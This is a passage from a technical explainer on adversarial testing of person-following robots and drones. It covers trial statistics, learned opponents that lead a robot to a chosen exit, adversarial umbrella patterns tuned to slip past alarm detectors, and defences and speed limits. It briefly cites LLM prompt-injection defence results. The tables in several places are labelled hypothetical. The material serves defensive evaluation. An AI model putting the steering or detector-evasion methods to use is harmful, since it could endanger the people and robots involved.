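so the fall of 10 percentage points is two standard errors, just past the usual threshold of 1.96. The separate intervals for the two rates overlap, which could wrongly suggest that there is no difference. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* warns against this mistake and tests the difference directly.

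Even with 100 episodes per condition, a test has only about a 50% chance of reaching the significance threshold if the true rates are 90% and 80%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 200 episodes per condition. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot arms, recommends at least 100 episodes per task to distinguish policies that differ by less than 10 points. By this calculation, 100 is too few for most such differences.

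Pairing the episodes, by running each one with and without the opponent, can help. Suppose that in the same 100 episodes, the robot failed only with the opponent in 12 and only without it in 2. If the opponent had no effect, a split at least that uneven would happen about 1.3% of the time, which is much stronger evidence than the unpaired comparison gives. Pairing helps less if the robot often gets different results on exact repeats, so the no-opponent condition is worth running twice to check how often this happens.

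The calculations assume independent trials. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark in which robots do a series of jobs without a reset, warns that treating jobs from one run as independent understates the uncertainty. Trials in a hall have the same problem if the robot starts each one where the last ended. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) notes that a claim about unseen objects depends on the number of objects tested, not the number of runs. Similarly, fifty trials with one lure give a good estimate of that lure's effect but little evidence about lures in general.

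A tester who keeps checking the results and stops as soon as they look convincing will too often find effects that don't exist. Sequential tests allow for repeated checking, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends them to measures other than success or failure, so they would suit a measure such as distance to a path. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a method that uses simulation to reduce the number of physical trials by up to a quarter when simulated and real results agree closely, but it saves none when they are unrelated.

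### A new opponent for every victim

An opponent learns to exploit the behavior of the robot it trained against. If it fails against another robot, that robot may be harder to steer, or it may just behave differently. A fair comparison requires training opponents against each robot with the same budget, as Zhong and colleagues did with their four trackers. Old opponents are still useful for checking that a known weakness has not returned. In Go, Tseng and colleagues found that any opponent that beat one version of their defended program also beat all the earlier versions.

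Training this many opponents takes a lot of computing time. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, tested simulated walking robots against attackers that altered the robots' inputs. For each training method and type of body, they used 2,328 attackers of three kinds, which took about 1,382 processor-hours. They say earlier studies used far fewer attackers, such as 30, 50 or 216. Using different kinds mattered because one robot scored 4,434 without an attack, 3,108 against one kind of attacker and 1,603 against another. A tester with only the weaker kind would have thought the robot fairly robust.

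For each method, Andam and colleagues also chose which trained robot to report based on how well it did under these attacks. This probably inflates the results a little, which testing the chosen robot against new attackers would avoid.

Testing many opponents and reporting only the best one can overstate how well the robot was steered. Suppose a tester tries 20 opponent routes that have no effect on the robot, with ten trials each, and the robot ends at the door the opponent wants by chance one time in five. There is about a 49% chance that at least one route will appear to work in five or more of its ten trials. The tester should choose a route using one set of trials and measure its effect on a separate set.

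A failed attack with a small budget is weak evidence of robustness. If three training runs all fail to find a weakness, the 95% interval for the success rate of such runs still extends to 71%, and it applies only to runs of the same length and kind. The tester should report the number of runs, the interactions in each, where the opponents started, and whether they were still improving at the end. It also helps to run the same search against a tracker with a known weakness, because if the search can't beat that tracker, its failure against a better one is no evidence of robustness.

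Researchers who test language models have reached a similar view. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) treats fixed attacks only as a baseline, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) fully or substantially broke 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each.

### Testing a person-following robot in a hall

The following test and its results are hypothetical. The test uses the threat statement for the hall, under which a stop within 2 metres of the opponent's exit counts as leading. Before each trial, the tester draws one of five exits for the target and a different one for the opponent.

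The tester freezes the robot's software and trains opponents in a simulated copy of the hall, in ten separate runs, rewarding them only when the robot stops at the drawn exit. Five people study the best opponent's routes and practise them 20 times each. The tester then prepares 50 new set-ups and runs each one under five conditions in random order. That makes 250 trials, or about 21 hours at five minutes each. The unseen opponent is possible only in the simulator. The robot moves at reduced speed, and someone holds a stop button. *BadWAM* (2026) kept its attacks on robot arms entirely in simulation because nobody could limit the consequences in advance. A tester who can't limit them in the hall should also use only simulation.

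The "random" person wears the same clothes, knows nothing about the test, and walks between random points before leaving by the drawn exit. The tester decides beforehand that the main comparison is between this person's route and the learned route.

| Condition | Robot stops at target's exit | At the drawn exit | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second person | 45 | 1 | 4 |
| Plain grey board, moved along the learned route | 27 | 15 | 8 |
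| Random person | 38 | 5 | 7 |
| Scripted walk | 35 | 6 | 9 |
| Learned route | 25 | 17 | 8 |

The person's learned route appears to lead the robot. The robot stopped at the exit drawn for the trial 34% of the time when the person followed that route and 10% of the time when the person moved randomly, a difference of three standard errors. Because the exits were drawn by lot, a habit of drifting to one side can't explain the difference. In the simulator, the effect disappears when the opponent is invisible, so it works through the camera.

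But the grey board did almost as well, though it looks nothing like the target. In 20 of the 50 set-ups, the target's own route passed within 2 metres of the drawn exit, and these set-ups produced 16 of the 17 apparent successes. The recordings show that the opponent had learned to cross in front of the camera just as the target passed the door, which made the robot lose the target and stop, as it always does when that happens. In the other 30 set-ups, the robot reached the drawn exit only once. The opponent had therefore made the robot fail beside a door it was passing anyway. The unseen condition could not have revealed this, because blocking the view also works through the camera.

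The tester now excludes any exit within 5 metres of the target's route, trains new opponents and prepares 50 new set-ups. The robot stops at the drawn exit in 19 trials with the learned route, 6 with the random person and 2 with the board. The difference between the learned route and the random person is 26 points, or about 3.1 standard errors. The robot has to leave its target's route to reach these exits, and it hardly ever does so for a board, so this is good evidence of leading. The rate for the learned route is 38%, with a 95% interval of about 25% to 53%. The trials use only five walkers, so the true range for other people could be wider.

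Even if the robot had never gone to the drawn exit in those 50 trials, the upper end of the interval would have been 7%. That limit would apply only to opponents trained in the same way and for as long.

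## Hardening the agent and checking that it holds

If a robot follows a lookalike to the wrong exit in 19 of 50 trials, its developer will probably start by training it against such opponents. Training of this kind made Zhong and colleagues' tracker much better at keeping track of its target among learned distractors, but the Go programs trained against their attackers still lost to new attackers.

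### Training against a rival robot

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CoMaTrack*, applied the idea to a vision-language-action model. In their simulator, two robot dogs follow the same person. Both start with the same network, which learned by imitation, and then improve by reinforcement learning, each with its own reward. A main part of the tracker's reward depends on its distance d from the person, in metres:

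r = exp( −½ × ((d − 2.25) / 0.75)² )

The tracker's reward reaches its maximum of 1 at 2.25 metres and is 0.41 at 1.25 metres. The rival's reward has the same form but peaks at 1.25 metres, so the rival tends to move into the space between the tracker and the person.

The rival gains nothing when the tracker fails, and it gets in the way only because both robots try to stay near the same person. It also looks like a robot dog, so the tracker is unlikely to mistake it for a human target. This training can teach the tracker to cope with a blocked view or a crowded path, but it gives the tracker little practice in telling its target from a lookalike.

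After imitation alone, the tracker succeeded in 88.2% of episodes. Reinforcement learning without a rival raised this to 89.5%, and training with the rival raised it to 92.1%. Collisions fell from 3.1% of episodes to 2.2% and then 0.9%. The final figures are identical to the tracker's EVT-Bench scores with one person in the scene, so these tests almost certainly included no rival. The results are therefore only modest evidence of better ordinary following, because training with the rival added 2.6 points to the success rate, and Lyu and colleagues found that an unchanged tracker's success rate varied by up to 2.7 points between repeated evaluations with distractors.

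The rival's behavior during training also mattered. A stationary rival helped only marginally, and one that moved at random made the tracker worse, much as AD-VAT had learned almost nothing from randomly walking distractors. The paper's conclusion describes improvement from a stationary rival to a random one to a competing one, but its results contradict this for the random rival.

Liu and colleagues also built a benchmark by adding a second robot dog to EVT-Bench's one-person episodes. The second dog starts half a metre in front of the tracker and either stands still, moves at random or follows the same person as the tracker. They compared their tracker with Uni-NaVid, the only other tracker whose trained network they could obtain.

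| Tracker | Success without the second dog | Success with it | Collisions without it | Collisions with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoMaTrack | 92.1% | 85.0% | 0.9% | 5.5% |
| Uni-NaVid | 53.3% | 42.4% | 12.6% | 23.8% |

CoMaTrack leads Uni-NaVid by 42.6 points on the new benchmark, but it already led by 38.8 points without the second dog. Adding the dog lowered CoMaTrack's score by 7.1 points and Uni-NaVid's by 10.9. Competitive training may explain some of that difference, but the trackers differ in too many other ways to tell. Running the imitation-trained version of CoMaTrack on the same benchmark would be a better comparison.

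In the hardest episodes, the second dog runs the same imitation-trained network that the tracker started from. That network learned to follow people, not to interfere with another robot or beat the finished tracker. The 85% therefore shows that the tracker can cope with a competitor for space, but not whether it can cope with an opponent trying to make it fail. To test that, a tester would have to freeze the finished tracker and train a new rival that earns reward when the tracker loses its target. To test steering, the rival should be a simulated person dressed like the target. The competitive training stage ran on four graphics cards, so training this rival may be feasible.

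### Choosing the right person

CoMaTrack's success rate falls from 92.1% with one person in the scene to 74.2% with distractors and 57.5% with an ambiguous instruction. These harder settings are closer to what an opponent would exploit. The table compares CoMaTrack with three trackers that had no competitive training: TrackVLA++, which adds memory and a reasoning step to TrackVLA; ABot-N0, a general navigation model; and ReferTrack, which picks one numbered box before it moves.

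| Tracker | Cameras | One target | Distractors | Ambiguous instruction | Collisions with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrackVLA++ | Several | 90.9% | 74.0% | 55.9% | 3.5% |
| CoMaTrack | Four | 92.1% | 74.2% | 57.5% | 2.1% |
| ABot-N0 | Several | 86.9% | 66.7% | 67.3% | 11.6% |
| ReferTrack | One | 89.4% | 73.3% | 74.1% | 7.6% |

The small differences in this table mean little. Lyu and colleagues found that the benchmark's published evaluation program carries information over from one episode to the next, and correcting this shifted their scores in the two harder settings by several points. But ReferTrack's lead of nearly 17 points over CoMaTrack with ambiguous instructions is too large to dismiss, especially since ReferTrack uses one camera and no reinforcement learning. With distractors, CoMaTrack is only 0.2 points ahead of TrackVLA++. Competitive training seems to have helped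 least when the hard part was identifying whom to follow.

Ye and colleagues tested which parts of ReferTrack accounted for its success with distractors. Success fell from 73.3% to 70.4% without the memory of chosen boxes, and to 55.7% when they also removed the step in which the network picks a box. Mistaking someone else for the target also seems to cause collisions, since supplying the target's true box cut the collision rate from 7.6% to 3.6%. Testers can also use a log of the chosen boxes to find when the robot switched to someone else.

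Any tracker that relies only on a verbal description will still have trouble when someone else fits it. In Xie and colleagues' trials with two people in black tops, drawing a box around the right person and using a network trained for boxes doubled the robot's successes. For many developers, this would be the easiest improvement to try first.

OA-VAT, by Sun and colleagues, describes its target by combining features from a reference picture, mirrored copies of it and, for people, computer-generated views from other angles. On one crowded street video, this description separated the target from other people by 0.28 on a similarity scale, compared with 0.08 for features taken directly from the underlying vision network. On a small real drone, OA-VAT succeeded in 81.6% of tests with distractors or long occlusions, compared with 18.9% for the best alternative.

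This description can drift onto someone else as OA-VAT updates it, so a developer could keep an unaltered copy of the original and reject any update that no longer resembles it. However, the robot would then reject the right person when the real target takes off a coat or walks into different light.

### Moving to keep the target in view

An opponent can also stand between the robot and its target. *VP-EVT* (Wen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) predicts whether a pedestrian will keep blocking the view if the robot follows as planned. If so, a second controller takes over from the ordinary one and moves the robot to a better viewpoint. It commits to 0.4 seconds of movement at a time and hands control back once the robot can see the target again from a suitable position.

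The test used 200 simulated episodes in which a pedestrian blocks the view for a long time and 200 without such a blockage. In the table, "ordinary follower" means the follower that VP-EVT takes over from.

| Follower | Success, view blocked | Longest loss of target, view blocked | Collisions, view blocked | Success, no long blockage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary follower | 1.0% | 19.9 s | 2.5% | 90.0% |
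| OA-VAT | 35.0% | 13.4 s | 31.0% | 73.0% |
| VP-EVT | 77.5% | 3.4 s | 9.5% | 90.0% |
| Human with a remote control | 92.5% | 1.2 s | 5.0% | 98.0% |

The 1.0% is partly a result of the test's design, since Wen and colleagues designed the first 200 episodes so that ordinary following would lead to a long blockage. VP-EVT's advantage over OA-VAT is more informative, although VP-EVT had trained on 20,000 similar episodes and OA-VAT had not. The result also shows how much OA-VAT's 93% depended on the kind of distraction used in its own tests.

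Better visibility came with more collisions. VP-EVT collided in 19 of the 200 blocked episodes, while the ordinary follower collided in 5. The second controller worked better when it waited until tracking had already become unreliable, with a success rate of 68.5%. When it ran all the time, success fell to 46.5% and nearly half the episodes included a collision.

None of the tests of ReferTrack, OA-VAT or VP-EVT included anyone trying to mislead the robot. The pedestrians who blocked VP-EVT's view followed predefined paths, whereas a deliberate blocker could step sideways whenever the robot did. If the robot always goes around a blocker on the open side, such a person might even use the defence to steer it by choosing where to stand. A new opponent should therefore earn reward for where the manoeuvre takes the robot, as well as for hiding the target.

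### When persistence ends in a collision

Lyu and colleagues found the same trade-off when they used reinforcement learning to make a small tracker follow its target for longer. With distractors, success rose from 41.4% to 44.0%, but collisions rose from 11.0% to 13.8%. Doubling the collision penalty did not help, and in one run it raised the collision rate by another 7 points.

The remedy, TRACE, leaves the trained tracker unchanged but adjusts some of its commands. A small second network estimates the risk of a collision from 84 numbers, including the sizes of the boxes around people, how clearly the target stands out from the next-best candidate, and the movement the tracker is about to make. If the risk score reaches 0.868, TRACE cuts sideways speed to 60% and forward speed to a quarter, for example from 0.8 to 0.2 metres per second. It doesn't change turning, so the robot keeps facing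 its target, and it never slows backward movement.

To find out whether any slowdown would do, they compared TRACE with cruder rules.

| Tracker, with distractors | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| After reinforcement learning | 44.0% | 13.8% |
| Slight slowdown at every step | 43.4% | 13.7% |
| TRACE's slowdown at random moments | 44.0% | 13.7% |
| TRACE's slowdown, 37 steps late | 43.7% | 14.0% |
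| Heavy slowdown at every step | 6.5% | 6.0% |
| TRACE | 46.0% | 9.8% |

TRACE acted on 1.6% of steps, so its benefit came from acting at the right moments. A rule that slowed the robot equally often, based only on its distance from a person, lowered collisions by 0.7 points, which could be chance.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the 84 numbers relied on the simulator to supply the boxes and identify which person was the target. With an ordinary person detector instead, the reduction shrank from 4.0 points to about 1.1. A misconfigured version that hardly ever acted produced almost the same reduction, so a 1.1-point change is within the noise. It is therefore uncertain how much TRACE would help a robot that has to find people for itself.

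TRACE also does little against steering. A robot that has chosen the wrong person will keep following them, but will slow down when a collision seems likely. This may make a diversion less dangerous, but it is unlikely to reduce how often an opponent leads the robot to a chosen exit. The tests included no deliberate opponent, so nobody yet knows whether a person could trigger the slowdown on purpose to let the target get away.

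### Moving the camera to expose a patch

Printed patterns need a different defence, because the robot may recognise its target from one viewpoint and not from another. *Embodied Active Defense* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lets the camera move before the system settles on an answer. One network combines each new image with its output from earlier ones, and a second network uses the result to select the next camera movement. With this defence, attacks absent from training succeeded 95% less often on average in tests on face recognition and object detection. For example, a reduction of that size would lower a success rate of 80% to 4%.

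The camera should move to where the next image will most reduce uncertainty about the answer. Wu and colleagues measure this uncertainty with entropy, which is high when several answers seem likely and zero when one is certain. If the system gives two identities a probability of one half each, the entropy is 1 bit. If a step to the left would change the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, and a step to the right to 0.7 and 0.3, the camera should move left because that leaves less entropy.

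| Camera movement | Entropy afterwards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Step to the left | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Step to the right | 0.88 bits | 0.12 bits |

The first version of the defence chose each camera movement by considering only the next image. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the camera therefore tends to go back to viewpoints it has already tried. Training that version also required a simulator through which the program could compute gradients, which real physical movement seldom allows. The new version uses reinforcement learning and counts the benefit of a movement over several steps. The paper again reports a 95% reduction in attack success, now in tests that also include object classification and detection for driving, and reports that the defence holds against attacks adapted to it.

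Neither system had to follow anyone. A robot that does has less freedom to look around, because it must keep up with its target and stepping aside takes time. Uncertainty can also be a poor guide. If a patch makes the system 99% sure of the wrong person, the entropy is only 0.08 bits, and the robot has almost no reason to look again. Training helps because it penalises wrong answers as well as uncertain ones, but it can't guarantee that every new patch will leave the system uncertain.

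A robot that defends itself by moving to inspect anything suspicious gives an opponent a new way to steer it. A test of this defence on a robot that follows a person should record where the robot goes when it sees an adversarial patch, even if it ends up recognising the right person.

### Alarms that look for inconsistencies

A developer can leave the tracker as it is and add a program that raises an alarm when the tracker's output looks wrong. *FlyTrap* tests three such programs against the patterned umbrella, which draws a drone closer by shrinking the tracker's box. PercepGuard checks whether the last ten boxes move and change size as a pedestrian's box would. VOGUES checks whether a separate object detector finds a person in the same place and whether the person's pose changes naturally. VisionGuard predicts the drone's motion from its recent motion and looks for departures from that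 prediction.

The researchers tried the original pattern and then a pattern adapted to each of the first two detectors. The figures are averages over four trackers on recorded video.

| What the camera sees | PercepGuard alarms | VOGUES alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Person, no umbrella | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Person with a plain umbrella | not reported | 66.3% |
| Original pattern | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| Adapted pattern | 2.8% | 52.4% |

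PercepGuard almost never raises an alarm once the attacker adapts the pattern to it, although it looks like a useful defence against the original pattern. Adapting the pattern to PercepGuard also didn't weaken the attack. On *FlyTrap*'s score for recorded images, the adapted pattern averaged 57.3%, slightly above the original's 53.6%. The pattern adapted to VOGUES averaged 48.0%.

VOGUES still raises an alarm about half the time for the adapted patterns, but it does so even more often for a plain umbrella. If the developer makes it tolerant enough to ignore ordinary umbrellas, it will also ignore most of the adapted patterns. FlyTrap had to rebuild part of VOGUES and convert it from following many people to following one, so the original might do somewhat better.

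VisionGuard raised no alarm during the attack at any tested setting, even those that caused false alarms during normal following. This test was much smaller than the others, with one simulated attack and one normal flight, each about 13 seconds long. The result still makes sense, because a drone approaching a shrinking box moves smoothly, as it would when following someone who is walking away.

Even a low false-alarm rate can be a nuisance. At ten checks a second, a rate of 0.7% gives about four false alarms a minute. The developer could make the agent wait for a full second of continuous alarms before acting, but one of the commercial drones flew 5 metres closer to the umbrella every second.

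Changing the tracker itself is harder. According to *FlyTrap*, most methods for making networks provably robust, or for training them on attacked images, protect image classifiers, and none were known for networks that follow a single object. Another method removes the disturbance from each image before the tracker uses it, but is too slow for a drone in flight.

### Limits outside the network

All these defences depend on some network interpreting images correctly. The developer can also limit what the robot may do, regardless of the network's output.

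| Limit | What it prevents | Cost in ordinary use | How an opponent could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate distance sensor | Approaching because the box has shrunk | Weight, power, limited range | Step in front of the sensor to make the robot back away |
| Minimum distance | Most contact caused by the robot | Trouble in narrow or crowded places | Stand close to the robot to hold it in place |
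| Cap on approach speed | Sudden lunges | The robot falls behind a running target | Run |
| Stop when identity is uncertain | Following a stranger for long | Frequent pauses in crowds | Create doubt and walk the target away |
| Confirmation at exits | Being led out of the building | A person has to respond | Cause so many requests that staff approve them without looking |

A separate distance sensor would remove the weakness that the umbrella exploits. A box shrunk to half its original length makes a person 12 metres away seem to be 24 metres away, but a laser rangefinder pointed at the umbrella would still read about 12 metres. If the controller used that reading, the shrunken box would not make the drone advance. The sensor would not help against a lookalike, who can walk at the right distance.

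Depth data alone doesn't prevent collisions either. Wen and colleagues also tested Adap-RPF, a follower that uses a depth camera. It collided in 8% of the episodes with a blocked view, more often than the ordinary follower, which had only a colour camera.

A minimum distance works only if the robot can stop in time. A robot moving at speed v, which takes t seconds to react and then brakes at a rate a, travels

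v × t + v² / (2a)

before it stops. Take a drone that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 4 metres per second squared.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.4 m |
| 2.5 m/s | 1.5 m |
| 5 m/s | 4.6 m |

If this drone starts braking 2 metres from a person, it can stop half a metre short of them when flying at 2.5 metres per second, but not at 5. The minimum distance and the speed cap therefore have to be set together. With a cap of 2.5 metres per second, a target who runs at 3.5 gets a metre further ahead of the drone every second. A speed cap also can't prevent a collision if a person walks into the drone.

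A blunt speed limit can greatly reduce an agent's performance, as the heavy slowdown did in the TRACE experiments. The proximity-based rule had little effect there, though it could intervene only as often as TRACE did. A stricter version would probably prevent more collisions but lose more targets.

A robot's most direct protection against being led away is to stop when it is unsure who its target is. ReferTrack can already answer that the target is not present, which could serve as the signal to stop. But a stopped robot soon falls too far behind. If the target walks away at 1.4 metres per second, the distance between them grows from 2.25 metres to more than 3, the upper limit of EVT-Bench's accepted range, in just over half a second. The robot then has to hurry to catch up, when the target is smaller in the image and other people may have come between them.

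An opponent who can't lead the robot away because of this limit may still be able to stop it whenever they like by walking beside its target in similar clothes. That is enough for an opponent who wants to escape the robot or separate it from its owner. A drone that hovers in place may also be easier to catch with a net. Letting the robot keep turning its camera while it stands still, as TRACE does when it slows, would at least help it find the target again. After a few seconds, the robot could also ask its operator to point out the target.

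### Testing the hardened robot again

The hardened robot needs new opponents trained with its alarms and limits switched on. Otherwise the opponents can't learn to avoid or exploit the stops and slowdowns. At least one opponent should be rewarded for making the robot stop.

The following results are hypothetical. They continue the test in the hall, but the robot now stops when it is unsure of its target. Each row has 50 trials, and all the opponents' exits are at least 5 metres from the target's route.

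| Robot and opponent | Reaches target's exit | Led to the opponent's exit | Stands still | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original robot, opponent trained against it | 24 | 19 | 2 | 5 |
| Hardened robot, no opponent | 42 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Hardened robot, old opponent | 33 | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| Hardened robot, new opponent trained to lead it | 18 | 14 | 13 | 5 |
| Hardened robot, new opponent trained to stop it | 9 | 1 | 37 | 3 |

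If the developer tested against only the old opponent, they would report that the defence had cut the rate of successful leading from 38% to 6%, a difference of more than four standard errors. The new opponent leads the robot in 28% of trials, 10 points below the original rate. That difference is about one standard error, so the test gives little evidence that the robot has become harder to lead.

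The developer could test whether each part of the defence is worth keeping by switching off one part at a time and training a new opponent each time. If the robot is just as easy to lead without the stopping rule, the developer should probably remove the rule, because it lets an opponent stop the robot in 37 of 50 trials. If the rule makes the robot harder to lead, the decision depends on the robot's job. A robot carrying luggage can wait for its owner to come back, but one carrying a patient's oxygen has to keep up with the patient.
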